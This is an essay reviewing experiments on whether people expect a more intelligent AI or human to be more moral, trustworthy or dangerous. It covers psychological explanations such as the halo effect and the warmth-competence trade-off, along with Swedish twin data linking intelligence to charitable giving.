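Describing the AI as more intelligent raised trust in it in every study except Pilot C, where trust fell slightly. In Study 1a, high intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI about as much as high morality did, from 2.70 to 4.29 for intelligence and from 3.10 to 4.68 for morality. For Tom, morality mattered far more. His trustworthiness was rated 2.15 when he was described as immoral and 6.15 when he was described as moral, while the ratings for a dull Tom and a clever Tom differed by less than a point.

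People may trust a clever machine to be accurate, as they trust a calculator, without thinking it means well. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review, treats trust in AI as resting on both perceived morality and perceived performance, so a single question about trustworthiness mixes the two. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment that involved performance alone. In it, 410 Americans decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. Participants who took the advice were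 relying on ChatGPT's knowledge and may have had no opinion about its motives.

Study 3 suggests that people's trust in OmegaAI and Tom rested mainly on expected gains in moral motivation. Among people who expected the same gain in moral competence, those who expected a bigger gain in motivation also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness. When the expected gain in motivation was the same, a bigger expected gain in competence went with slightly less trust. That makes sense if understanding right and wrong better, without caring more about others, would make someone better at swindling people.

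Danger ratings for the AI followed no single pattern as its intelligence increased. They rose clearly in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, hardly moved in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and fell a little in Pilot B and Study 2b, though the evidence for those falls was weak. Ratings for Tom rose in all five studies that included him, by 0.17, 0.47, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.20 in order, though the rise in Study 1a could be chance. Myers and Everett write in their general discussion that "higher intelligence reduced fear only of humans, not AI", but their own tables contradict this, because no experiment found less fear of a more intelligent Tom and the only falls were for the AI.

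The paper attributes the mixed results for AI to two opposing effects. Intelligence makes an agent more capable of harm, but people also expect it to make the agent more motivated to act morally, which reassures them. In Study 3, participants who expected a bigger gain in moral motivation did expect less danger, though the link was weak.

The starting point probably matters as well. In Studies 1a to 2b, people rated the very unintelligent OmegaAI between 4.4 and 4.7 for danger, compared with roughly 4 for the starting systems in Pilots C and D. A very stupid AI is dangerous too, especially if someone puts it in charge of something, so making it smarter removes one kind of danger while adding another. Pilot B fits this explanation. Its unintelligent OmegaAI invented proteins that don't exist while designing a vaccine, and people found it a little more dangerous than the version that succeeded.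 Study 3 does not fit, because danger ratings rose there even when the AI started out very unintelligent. That study asked directly about the change, which may have made people think harder about what a superintelligent machine could do.

The averages in Study 3 don't show whether the same people expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. If the answers were normally distributed, about 78% of participants expected more trustworthiness and 68% expected more danger, so at least 46% expected both. The true figure could be lower, since many people may have left a slider at zero. The two expectations are compatible, because people can think that a smarter machine will probably treat them well but could do far more damage if it doesn't.

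### Starting from a machine like today's

The jump from "very low" to superhuman intelligence is far larger than any company's next model will make. If people think a machine needs some intelligence to be moral at all, Studies 1a to 3 could produce a strong effect even if nobody expects intelligence above that level to make a machine more moral.

Pilots C and D are the best check. In Pilot C, 362 people first read about an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT, and about half of them then read that a breakthrough had made it superintelligent. Its morality rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46. In Pilot D, 332 people first read about an OmegaAI that was an early attempt at an autonomous system, no better than current models and sometimes worse. Its rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12. Both increases are well below the 1.11 points in Study 1b. Participants in the pilots also rated something different, and closer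 to what AI researchers mean by alignment. They rated how far the AI would support the ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important, whereas participants in Study 1b rated only how moral it was.

Some of the shortfall comes from a smaller rise in rated intelligence. Participants in Pilot C rated the ChatGPT-like system 4.92 out of 7 for intelligence and the superintelligent one 5.87, a rise of less than a point. For each additional point of rated intelligence, rated morality rose by about 0.25 points in Pilot C, 0.2 in Pilot D and 0.3 in Study 1b. People therefore seem to keep inferring morality from intelligence above the level of a 2023 chatbot, but only weakly.

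In Pilot C the danger rating rose from 4.06 to 4.89, more than three times as much as the morality rating did, and trust declined. Pilot C is the experiment closest to the situation the public faces, and its participants expected the smarter machine to be very slightly more moral and considerably more dangerous. The larger effects in the later studies exaggerate how much this belief would reassure anyone about the next generation of AI.

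### One trait at a time

Participants in Study 1a learned a single fact about OmegaAI and then had to answer "given" that fact, so they had no other basis for an answer. Even a person with no firm view about intelligence and morality might choose a higher number for the cleverer agent, because the experts' praise sounds favourable or because the researchers seem to expect it.

Some of the evidence is less open to this objection. In Pilot C, before participants read about a breakthrough, those who thought the ChatGPT-like system more intelligent also tended to think it more moral (r = 0.24). In Pilot D, the correlation at that stage was 0.31. Everyone in each pilot had read the same description, so differences in what they read can't explain these correlations. But some people give higher ratings than others on any scale, and that alone can produce a modest correlation.

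Outside an experiment, people usually know something about a machine's purpose or record as well as its ability. Myers and Everett never varied intelligence and morality together, but they suggest that others should. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) did something similar with 400 Americans in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. Each participant had ten tokens, worth a penny each, and could send any number to another player. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the other player could return any amount. Participants believed that this player was either a human or an AI agent. The researchers described it as either a partner who wanted what was best for the participant or an opponent who wanted what was best for itself, and gave its skill at the game as 1/10 or 10/10.

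Good intentions mattered more than competence even when the other player was an AI, contrary to Samson and Zaleskiewicz's prediction. Across humans and AI agents, people sent 6.3 tokens to well-meaning players and 4.2 to self-interested ones, but 5.6 to skilled players and 4.9 to unskilled ones. A self-interested AI received 3.5 tokens, compared with 4.9 for a self-interested human, while well-meaning humans and AI agents received the same amount. So when people are told a machine's intentions, they rely on that information much more than on the machine's ability.

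Skill still had a small effect, even though returning tokens takes no skill and a clever opponent has no more reason to return them than a stupid one. The extra two thirds of a token may come from the inference from ability to character that Myers and Everett measured. It may also come from a vague feeling that a player rated 10/10 is better to deal with.

### Other people and other studies

All nine samples were British, so the results may not hold in countries with different attitudes to machines. Myers and Everett also asked people how much they knew about AI and, in several studies, gave them a short quiz on its everyday uses. In general, people who knew more made the inference about as strongly as those who knew less. In Study 2b, however, most people answered every quiz question correctly, so the quiz could not separate experts from everyone else.

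No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet, and the closest recent studies measure different things. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities, 14 of them real AI systems. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, ranked first among the AI systems for planning and self-control, with a score close to a chicken's. It ranked much lower for moral agency, where a Tesla self-driving car led the AI systems with a score close to a chimpanzee's. The researchers measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how much responsibility it would deserve. People can blame a car for a crash without any view on whether it means well, so these rankings are weak evidence against the idea that people infer morality from intelligence.

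PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a test in which Zhang and Zhao had 447 people in China chat with an AI program that was either warm and friendly or logical and competent. Chatting with a program is more natural than reading a paragraph about OmegaAI. But a program can talk in a logical style without being any more intelligent than a friendly one.

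The low absolute ratings that OmegaAI received are consistent with the results of a survey in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). In that survey, 286 people rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale where 3 meant "somewhat". They were even less willing to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice. People can believe that more intelligence makes a machine more moral and still doubt that any machine will become as moral as they are.

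Koverola and colleagues (2022), however, found that people regarded humans with technologically enhanced, superhuman minds as less moral and less human. Myers and Everett suggest this is because tampering with a human brain seems unnatural, a worry that wouldn't apply to a computer. But the finding is still hard to reconcile with the result for Tom, who also became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill and whose morality rating rose a little.

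### Whether the inference is a mistake

Myers and Everett call the belief a "moral illusion", which assumes that it is wrong. But participants may have been making a sensible guess. The AI systems most people have used come from companies that train them to be helpful and harmless, and if newer products have been both cleverer and better behaved, it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one. People can expect this without believing that intelligence causes good behaviour, just as they can expect newer cars to be both faster and safer without believing that speed causes safety.

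Myers and Everett reply that the objection works for moral competence but not for moral motivation. A common method of safety training rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, and they think this produces behaviour that people approve of but no real concern for people. Their reply assumes that participants had real concern in mind when they rated motivation. Asked how motivated OmegaAI is to help others, a person might give it a high score because they expect it to behave helpfully, much as people call a guide dog devoted without any theory of what it thinks or feels.

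The experiments provide a better answer, because in Studies 1b, 2b and 3 only intelligence changed and the text mentioned no further safety work. Participants could still have imagined that responsible developers were behind OmegaAI, but not behind Tom, whom no company had trained. They expected Tom to care more too, and in Study 3 they attributed this to his increased intelligence. Many people therefore seem to believe that intelligence itself improves motives, whatever else they believe about AI companies.

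If so, their expectations could be right about today's products for the wrong reason, and would fail for a powerful model released without safety training. Myers and Everett also worry that people who think smarter machines are automatically safer will see less need to fund safety work. None of the nine experiments tested this prediction about policy. The danger ratings give some reason to doubt it, since people in Pilot C and Study 3 expected a smarter AI to be more moral but also feared it more.

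## Why the inference comes naturally

Most people who expect a cleverer machine to care more about others have had no way to check a machine's motives. Psychologists have several explanations for such expectations, and they developed most of them by studying how people judge each other, long before chatbots existed. The explanations differ on when the inference should be strong and when it should fail, so the results for OmegaAI and Tom help somewhat in choosing between them.

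### The halo effect

The simplest candidate explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good trait has others. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), which drew partly on ratings of soldiers. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with his ratings for character and at 0.51 with his ratings for physique. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual traits. He concluded that a general impression of each man was influencing every rating.

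High correlations do not prove an error, however, because good traits might really go together. To test for one, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students rated how much they would like him on an eight-point scale, giving the warm version 5.48 on average and the cold version 3.18. Most who saw the warm version also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the interviews with the sound off, and their ratings of his looks hardly differed between the two.

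The students did not notice that liking or disliking the man had affected their other ratings. Most denied it, and those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect can't fully explain the belief about machines, because people expected intelligence to improve OmegaAI's moral competence more than its moral motivation. If calling an AI extremely intelligent just made people think better of it overall, all its good traits should gain about equally. It should also seem less dangerous, but the danger ratings often rose.

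Another of their arguments fits the results for Tom but not for OmegaAI. They write that greater morality raised expected intelligence more than greater intelligence raised expected morality, whereas a halo effect should work equally in both directions. In Study 1b, becoming moral added 0.55 points to Tom's intelligence rating, and becoming intelligent added only 0.22 to his morality rating. For OmegaAI the two gains were 0.99 and 1.11, close to the equal gains a halo effect would produce.

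A halo effect is still possible in Study 3, even though people there said outright that higher intelligence would improve the agent's motives. People whose judgement came from a halo could easily report it afterwards as a belief about causes. Nisbett and Wilson's students also confidently explained their judgements but got the direction of cause and effect wrong.

### Why wrongdoers seem less able

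In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues asked people to sort trait words into groups, each describing someone they knew. Two dimensions, social and intellectual goodness, accounted for most of the sorting. Susan Fiske and others later called them warmth and competence. Warmth is about whether someone means well, and competence is about whether they can act on their intentions. Fiske and her colleagues described the two as nearly independent, but Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, cite positive correlations between people's judgements of them, 0.43 in Rosenberg's study and 0.49 in a later one.

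Stellar and Willer tested whether learning about a person's morals changes how competent the person seems. People might see a wrongdoer as an "inept sinner", an "evil genius", or no more or less competent than anyone else. In a pilot study, 80% of 98 Americans said that you can't infer anything about how good someone is at their job from immoral behaviour in their private life.

They judged differently when they were given actual cases. In one experiment, 490 students read about three men and guessed how good each was at his job, on a scale from 0 to 10. Men who had shoplifted, neglected an elderly parent or cheated on a spouse averaged 4.57, and men who had behaved well in the same situations averaged 7.40. Other students read that the men had failed to learn a skill such as swimming, or had learned it quickly, and gave them 6.29 and 6.63. Stellar and Willer admit that theft reflects worse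 on a man than poor swimming does, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Stellar and Willer attribute the inference to social intelligence, the ability to understand other people and handle social situations. A man who cheats his colleagues seems not to understand how they feel, or what they will do when they find out. Stellar and Willer had 190 people read about something good or bad a man had done, then rate him on 41 positive traits. His conduct changed the ratings of sociable traits more than the rest, which supports their explanation because a halo effect should change all the ratings about equally.

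That argument and the similar one by Myers and Everett are weaker than they seem, because well-known halos are uneven too. Stellar and Willer themselves cite a 1991 review of research on good looks by Alice Eagly and colleagues. It found that attractive people seemed more sociable and popular, but that looks had much less effect on their perceived integrity or concern for others. If that pattern counts as a halo, unevenness alone doesn't rule one out.

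Two of their other tests only partly supported the social intelligence explanation. In the first, 195 people watched a man receive $40 because another player had trusted him with $10. They rated his competence at 8.16 out of 10 if he split the money and 5.23 if he kept it all. Stellar and Willer expected his selfishness to affect predictions of how well he would build a tower in a group more than predictions of how well he would build one alone, but it did not. In the second, 205 participants read co-workers' ratings of a man. With no information about his social intelligence, participants rated him 0.88 points less competent if he was immoral than if he was moral. The gap was only 0.30 when the co-workers rated him as highly socially intelligent, but a reduction of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

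All of these experiments tested whether people infer ability from morals, which is the reverse of the belief about machines. But the same idea can work in the other direction. If cruelty is a failure to understand people, a machine that understands them better should be less cruel. OmegaAI should then improve more morally if it becomes brilliant at reading people than if it becomes brilliant at chemistry. None of the nine experiments compared these two kinds of ability. People did infer morals from ability when "intelligence" meant only skill at reaching goals, but they may have assumed that reaching most goals involves dealing with people.

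The pension swindler is an awkward case for this way of thinking because he makes his living by reading people. Stellar and Willer suggest that observers would see someone like him as Machiavellian and therefore competent. People can apparently imagine a mind that understands others and exploits them, though it may not be the first kind they think of.

### When cleverness seems cold

The evil genius is a stock figure in films, and many people believe that very clever people are difficult or odd. Tanja Gabriele Baudson surveyed a representative sample of 1,029 Germans for *The Mad Genius Stereotype* (2016). About two thirds thought gifted people were highly able but had social and emotional problems. The others thought they were highly able and had no special problems. In an earlier experiment, Baudson and Franzis Preckel (2013) gave 321 teachers and trainee teachers short descriptions of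 pupils. The teachers expected gifted pupils to be more introverted and less agreeable than pupils of average ability. Agreeableness is the standard personality trait closest to kindness, so this expectation is nearly the opposite of the folk belief.

Stereotypes of whole groups often show the same trade-off between competence and warmth. Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, found that information about one tended to move judgements of the other in the opposite direction. In the experiments, which Schmitz and Yzerbyt describe in *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation*, participants read about the behaviour of people in two invented groups. One group was clearly more competent, and nothing in the descriptions settled which was warmer. Participants rated the more competent group as less warm. The trade-off also appeared when the groups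 differed in warmth, but it was somewhat weaker. Judgements of real groups show a similar pattern. French and Belgian respondents agreed that the French were more competent and the Belgians warmer.

Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt found in *You want to appear competent?* that negative information about a group's warmth made the group seem more competent, and that negative information about its competence made it seem warmer.

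People may have several motives for balancing their judgements like this. Giving each group something to be proud of keeps the peace between them. An unequal society also looks fairer if the rich are seen as cold and the poor as friendly. And balanced judgements protect the person making them from seeming prejudiced. To check whether people were only being polite, Schmitz and Yzerbyt used a timed sorting task that makes it hard to adjust answers for appearances. Outside observers still balanced their judgements. Participants who believed they belonged to the more competent group called the other group warmer when asked directly, but did not favour it in this way in the timed task.

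The inference depends largely on whether people are judging an individual or a group. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, a single person who seems warm usually seems competent too, whereas a group that seems high on one trait tends to seem lower on the other. Schmitz and Yzerbyt add that this trade-off appears more readily when people compare two targets on both dimensions at once. It also seems specific to warmth and competence, because the halo effect returns when people rate the groups on another trait, such as health.

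Warmth in these studies often means friendliness, not morality. Stellar and Willer tested the two separately with 193 people. Participants judged a man less competent when his co-workers had given him a low score for morality than when they had given him a high one (5.28 against 6.27). A low score for warmth made no reliable difference (6.00 against 5.77). Someone can therefore think a very intelligent person is unfriendly and still trust him.

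Myers and Everett's participants read about one AI at a time, which is when a halo effect is most likely. Public debate often sets AI against humanity, and when people compare the two groups, a more competent machine might seem colder. One result loosely fits this idea, since people expected an extremely intelligent OmegaAI to be less moral than the average person. But they expected an unintelligent OmegaAI to be even less moral, so a general distrust of machines explains the result at least as well. Showing people a clever AI and a dull one side by side would be a better test.

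In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, Koverola and colleagues found another exception: people gave technologically enhanced humans low moral ratings. But people accepted brain technology that restored ordinary abilities and objected when it took someone beyond the human range, so they were not reacting to intelligence as such.

### The good self within

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe proposed a different source of optimism in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their experiments, people were more likely to think a behaviour expressed who someone was "deep down" if they approved of it. For example, observers tend to think that a deadbeat father who becomes devoted to his children is showing his true self, but that a devoted father who becomes a deadbeat has been led away from his.

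Observers' judgments of a person's true self depended on their own values. Newman and his colleagues described a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as his true self. It made little difference whether the side that observers approved of was a belief or a feeling.

This belief could explain why people expect Tom to improve. If he is good underneath, his faults come from confusion or a bad upbringing, and a pill that helps him think clearly should let that goodness show. Applying the belief to OmegaAI requires assuming that a machine has a good self too, which people may be willing to do. Julian De Freitas, Kevin Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people regard a nation as more truly the same nation after it improves than after it gets worse. They traced this to a belief that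 things in general are good in their essence.

Even so, the explanation fits the evidence badly. A good inner self is easier to imagine in a man than in a machine, so Tom's ratings should have improved more with intelligence than OmegaAI's did. They improved less in Studies 1b and 2b and about as much in Study 3, perhaps partly because they were better to begin with. Nobody asked the participants what either agent was like deep down, which would have tested the explanation directly.

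### Expecting others to come round

Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people expect more of the population to share their views in the future. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Donald Trump's supporters expected more growth in his support than his opponents did, and the same pattern held for scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment. The effect was larger than the tendency to overestimate how many people already share one's views, and it was strongest for views that people considered objective. The researchers also showed, in a field experiment on political donations with 660,542 people, that the effect could change behaviour.

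People who think others will come to share their views as they learn more might expect the same of a machine that can learn everything. On this account, people expect a superintelligence to adopt their own morality rather than become moral by some neutral standard. Vegetarians, for example, would expect it to close slaughterhouses, while farmers would expect it to make slaughterhouses more efficient. The OmegaAI experiments can't confirm this because their questions were about morality in general or values that humans agree on, so participants could all give high ratings with different values in mind. The original studies also concerned changes in people over time, and their participants may have been thinking of younger generations or changing fashions rather than the results of careful thought.

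### Moral truth and the pentagon-makers

Someone who believes in moral truths has a more explicit reason for optimism, because a more intelligent mind should discover more of them. *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, examines how common that belief is. Participants treated some moral claims almost like scientific facts. For example, they thought that if two people disagreed about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, one of them had to be mistaken. They were much less willing to say this about abortion. People who reason this way should expect a superintelligence to share their view of bank robbery, but not necessarily their view of abortion.

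Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found a limit to this confidence that matters for machines. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), participants read about acts such as stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife, then considered two judges who disagreed about whether the act was wrong. One judge was always a fellow student. The other was a second student, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe, or a Pentar, an alien whose species doesn't care about friendship or love and mainly wants more equilateral pentagons in the universe.

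When the two judges shared a culture, participants tended to agree that at least one of them must be wrong. They agreed less when one judge came from the tribe, and tended to disagree when one was a Pentar, an alien. Many people who sound like moral realists when the judges share a culture are therefore closer to relativists when one judge is an alien.

Pentars are similar to the paperclip maximiser. If people thought a superintelligence had that kind of mind, their belief in moral truth would give them little reason to expect it to share their morals. That belief can support the expectation only if they imagine OmegaAI's mind as rather like their own. The experiments don't show whether they do, because the descriptions did not mention how the AI's mind differed from a human one. Testing a version of OmegaAI with a Pentar's interests would show how far the inference depends on imagining a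 humanlike mind.

Sarkissian's result has another possible explanation. Participants may have thought that a Pentar who says stabbing is fine doesn't mean by "fine" what humans mean, so neither side has to be wrong. They could then believe that some moral truths hold everywhere while doubting that the Pentar was talking about those truths. They would still have no reason to expect the Pentar to behave well.

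### Treating a machine like a person

People treat computers socially without deciding to. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then assess how well it had done. Those who typed their assessment into the same computer rated it more kindly than those who typed it into a different one. They acted as if to spare its feelings, though they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

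Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered a theory of such behaviour in *On Seeing Human* (2007). People know more about humans, particularly themselves, than about any other kind of agent, so they start from that knowledge when judging animals, gods and gadgets. They do this especially when they lack company or want to predict what the thing will do. They then correct for the differences, but often too little.

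Anyone who believes that clever people are kinder could extend that belief to machines, starting from what they know of humans and adjusting for the differences. Myers and Everett consider this possible, but note that the adjustment should make the perceived link between intelligence and morality weaker for machines, and in two of their experiments it was stronger. They suggest that people think humans are moral by intuition, which takes no great intellect, whereas a machine would have to calculate what is right. They propose extending the research to animals and hypothetical aliens. If people expect intelligence to have less effect on morality as the agent becomes less human, they are probably extending their beliefs about humans.

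People can credit a machine with some of the mental abilities of a living thing but not others. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure or pain than a rock. Even the AI system that scored highest for feeling, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below an ant. AI systems did better on planning and self-control, where their scores on the whole fell between those of inanimate objects and ants.

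Someone might also expect good behaviour because of who built the machine. A person who assumes that decent engineers chose a tool's purpose will expect a better tool to be better for people. Tom had no developers, though Myers and Everett remark that people might have been thinking of divine or evolutionary purposes. The assumption could still contribute to what people expect of AI. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants that OmegaAI belonged to a hospital and the other half that it belonged to a fraud ring.

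### Whether kindness needs feeling

According to a rival belief, kindness depends on feeling, so a machine without feelings could never care about anyone, however clever it became. A 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds on two separate scales. One, called agency, covers abilities such as planning and self-control. The other, called experience, covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Ladak and colleagues report that people in that survey placed a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but about level with a dead person for experience.

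Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked more directly about feeling and morality in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Neither group reached a consensus on whether AI systems with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity than those without it.

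The public and the researchers agreed more about danger. Among the public, 59% thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The survey had no question about their reasons. Some may have thought that a machine that can suffer could also resent the people who made it suffer. Others may simply have found the idea of such a machine unsettling. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported in 2012 that people found a supercomputer more unnerving if it could feel than if it could only plan and act.

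Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while there was no task on the list for which a majority of researchers thought so. The public may believe that treating others well requires feeling. They may equally believe that doing these jobs skillfully requires it, since a therapist who has never felt grief might give bad advice about it.

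Someone who thinks that kindness requires feeling, and that machines have none, should not expect a cleverer machine to be any kinder. Most people think that machines probably don't feel. In 2024, the public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system had subjective experience was 5%, and AI researchers' was 1%. Yet Myers and Everett's participants expected OmegaAI to become more concerned about harm after reading only that it had become more intelligent. Either few of them thought that caring requires feeling, or they assumed that a cleverer machine would feel more. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence for the second explanation. After people saw ChatGPT's answers to three short prompts, they rated it higher for planning and acting, and also for feeling.

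## Whether intelligent people give and help more

People who expect intelligence to make a machine kinder may be generalising from the humans they know, so it matters whether intelligent humans are more generous. The largest body of evidence comes from Sweden. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked the test scores of 1.2 million people to official records of whether they gave to charity, voted and had an environmentally friendly car. People with higher scores were more likely to do each of these.

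### Test scores and official records

Nearly all the people in the study were men born between 1951 and 1979, who had to take the Swedish military's tests at 18 or 19. The tests covered logical, verbal and spatial ability and technical comprehension. Recruits had a reason to try, because high scorers got more attractive positions. Elinder and Erixson then looked up what the same men did decades later, mostly in middle age, so they did not have to rely on the men's own reports of their good deeds.

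A man counted as a giver if he gave 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity at least once between 2012 and 2015. Charities reported these gifts to the tax agency because donors could get a tax reduction for them in those years. He counted as a voter if he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, when turnout was 45.5%. The car counted if it belonged to anyone in his household and ran at least partly on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

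According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, men who scored one SD higher in intelligence were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car. Relative figures like these can make a small difference look large. In Elinder and Erixson's 2023 draft, which has almost the same results, the increase in giving is 7.1 percentage points, which implies that about 17% of all the men gave. So about 17 in 100 men of average intelligence gave, compared with 24 in 100 of those one SD above average. If you pick one man from each group at random, there is a 20% chance that only the more intelligent man gave, a 13% chance that only the average man did, and a 67% chance that both or neither did.

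The slopes convert to correlations. If a share p of people do something, and the share rises by b for each SD of ability, then

r = b / √(p(1 − p))

For giving, this is 0.071 divided by 0.38, or about 0.19.

| Act | Higher likelihood per SD of ability (published) | In percentage points (draft) | Equivalent correlation | Higher likelihood per SD within twin pairs (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 40% | 7.1 | 0.19 | 26% |
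| Voting | 31% | 12.8 | 0.26 | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 1.7 | 0.05 | 13% |

Giving keeps rising with test scores up to the top band. Men in that band, equivalent to an IQ above 126, gave more than twice as often as average men and more than five times as often as men in the bottom band, with IQs below 76. So the link can't all come from men at the bottom who struggle to manage their affairs. Of the four scores, the logical and verbal ones measure general intelligence best, and they predicted all three acts better than the spatial and technical ones did.

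About 3,000 women had also taken the tests. Among them, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 22% higher likelihood of giving and a 16% higher likelihood of voting, but there was no clear link with the car. These women had volunteered for military service, so they may not be typical.

### Comparing twin brothers

Family background could explain these links, so Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers, 5,890 pairs of them in the draft. For giving, they fitted this equation:

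giving = β × ability + γ × personality + pair effect + error

Each pair's effect absorbs everything the brothers share, such as parents, school and neighbourhood, so β depends only on differences between brothers. β estimates how much more likely a man is to give than a twin who scored one SD lower.

When the twins were treated as unrelated individuals, one SD higher ability was associated with a 7.6 percentage point higher rate of giving and a 12.9 point higher rate of voting. Within pairs, the differences were 4.7 and 4.8 points. About three fifths of the link with giving therefore remained, but less than two fifths of the link with voting. Perhaps families pass on the habit of voting more than the habit of giving. The estimate for cars hardly changed, but it was imprecise in both analyses. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable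 giving*, reports that the estimate for cars was not statistically significant in the published version, which had 5,786 pairs.

The personality score came from a psychologist's assessment of each recruit's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. It predicted none of the three acts once ability and the pair effect were in the equation. A steadier, more responsible man was no more likely to give than his equally clever twin. But the psychologists were assessing fitness for military service, so the score is a poor measure of how much a man cared about other people.

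The twin comparison also controls only partly for genes. Elinder and Erixson identified twins as men with the same biological parents who were born in the same quarter of the same year, so their sample mixes identical and fraternal pairs. Fraternal pairs probably account for most of the differences in scores between twins, so genes that affect both intelligence and generosity could still explain part of the remaining link.

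Genes seem to influence generosity. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation in how people give and take risks in experiments. *Learning to give* (2026) used siblings from a long-running study in Wisconsin to look for genes that influence both schooling and generosity. People whose genes favoured more years of education were more likely to give blood, donate money and volunteer. These genes explained only about 2% of the variation, and much less once the analysis accounted for how much education people had received, so they may influence generosity mainly by keeping people in school.

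Elinder and Erixson also corrected the twin estimates for chance errors in the tests, using earlier estimates of the tests' reliability, and the results barely changed.

Researchers can also compare people with their younger selves. Elinder and Erixson cite Russell James (2011), who found that elderly Americans gave less to charity as their mental abilities declined. A person's genes and childhood don't change in old age, so they can't explain the decline in giving. But the illnesses that damage memory also bring medical bills and make it harder to deal with post and bank accounts.

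The evidence from twins and elderly Americans makes it likely that intelligence has some causal effect on giving, though a smaller one than the 40% figure suggests.

### Money and schooling

If intelligence does increase giving, the reason may have little to do with kindness. Clever people earn more on average, and a gift of 200 kronor is a smaller sacrifice for a surgeon than for a cleaner. Elinder and Erixson checked this by adjusting the twin estimates for income, education, marriage and parenthood. The adjustment made little difference in the draft, while in the published version education explained some of the link but most of it remained. Erixson told Uppsala University that clever people "are not more prosocial simply because they earn more money" and that education played an important role.

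Research on social class gives a rough check on the result for income. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that people of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with an average correlation of 0.065. The correlation for income alone was 0.061, according to the *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*.

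Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed part of the same data and found a stronger correlation between social class and helping, 0.12, for acts that cost money and involve no contact with the person helped. Giving to charity is usually an act of this kind. If intelligence correlates with class at 0.5, a high estimate when class means income, then class would account for a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 between intelligence and giving, roughly a third of the 0.19 in Sweden. With the figure for income alone, it would account for about a sixth. Resources probably explain some of the generosity of intelligent people, but not most of it.

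The effect of schooling is harder to judge, because people who stay in education differ from those who leave. Sweden lengthened its compulsory schooling in the 1950s and 1960s and put more emphasis on raising good citizens, and municipalities made the change at different times. Elinder writes in the final report on *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, a research project funded in 2019, that the new schools did not make pupils more generous to charity, more tolerant, or more likely to give blood or vote than the old schools had. The reform reveals little about the effects of a university degree, but it is a reason to doubt that more schooling makes people kinder.

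### Help that no register records

The Swedish records cover only some kinds of generosity. A gift was recorded only if the donor gave his personal identity number to an approved charity that helped people in need or supported research. Recorded gifts make up 47% of what approved charities received. The rest came from bequests, organisations and donors who gave small sums or stayed anonymous. The records also leave out coins given to beggars, money sent to a cousin abroad and help such as driving a neighbour to hospital every week.

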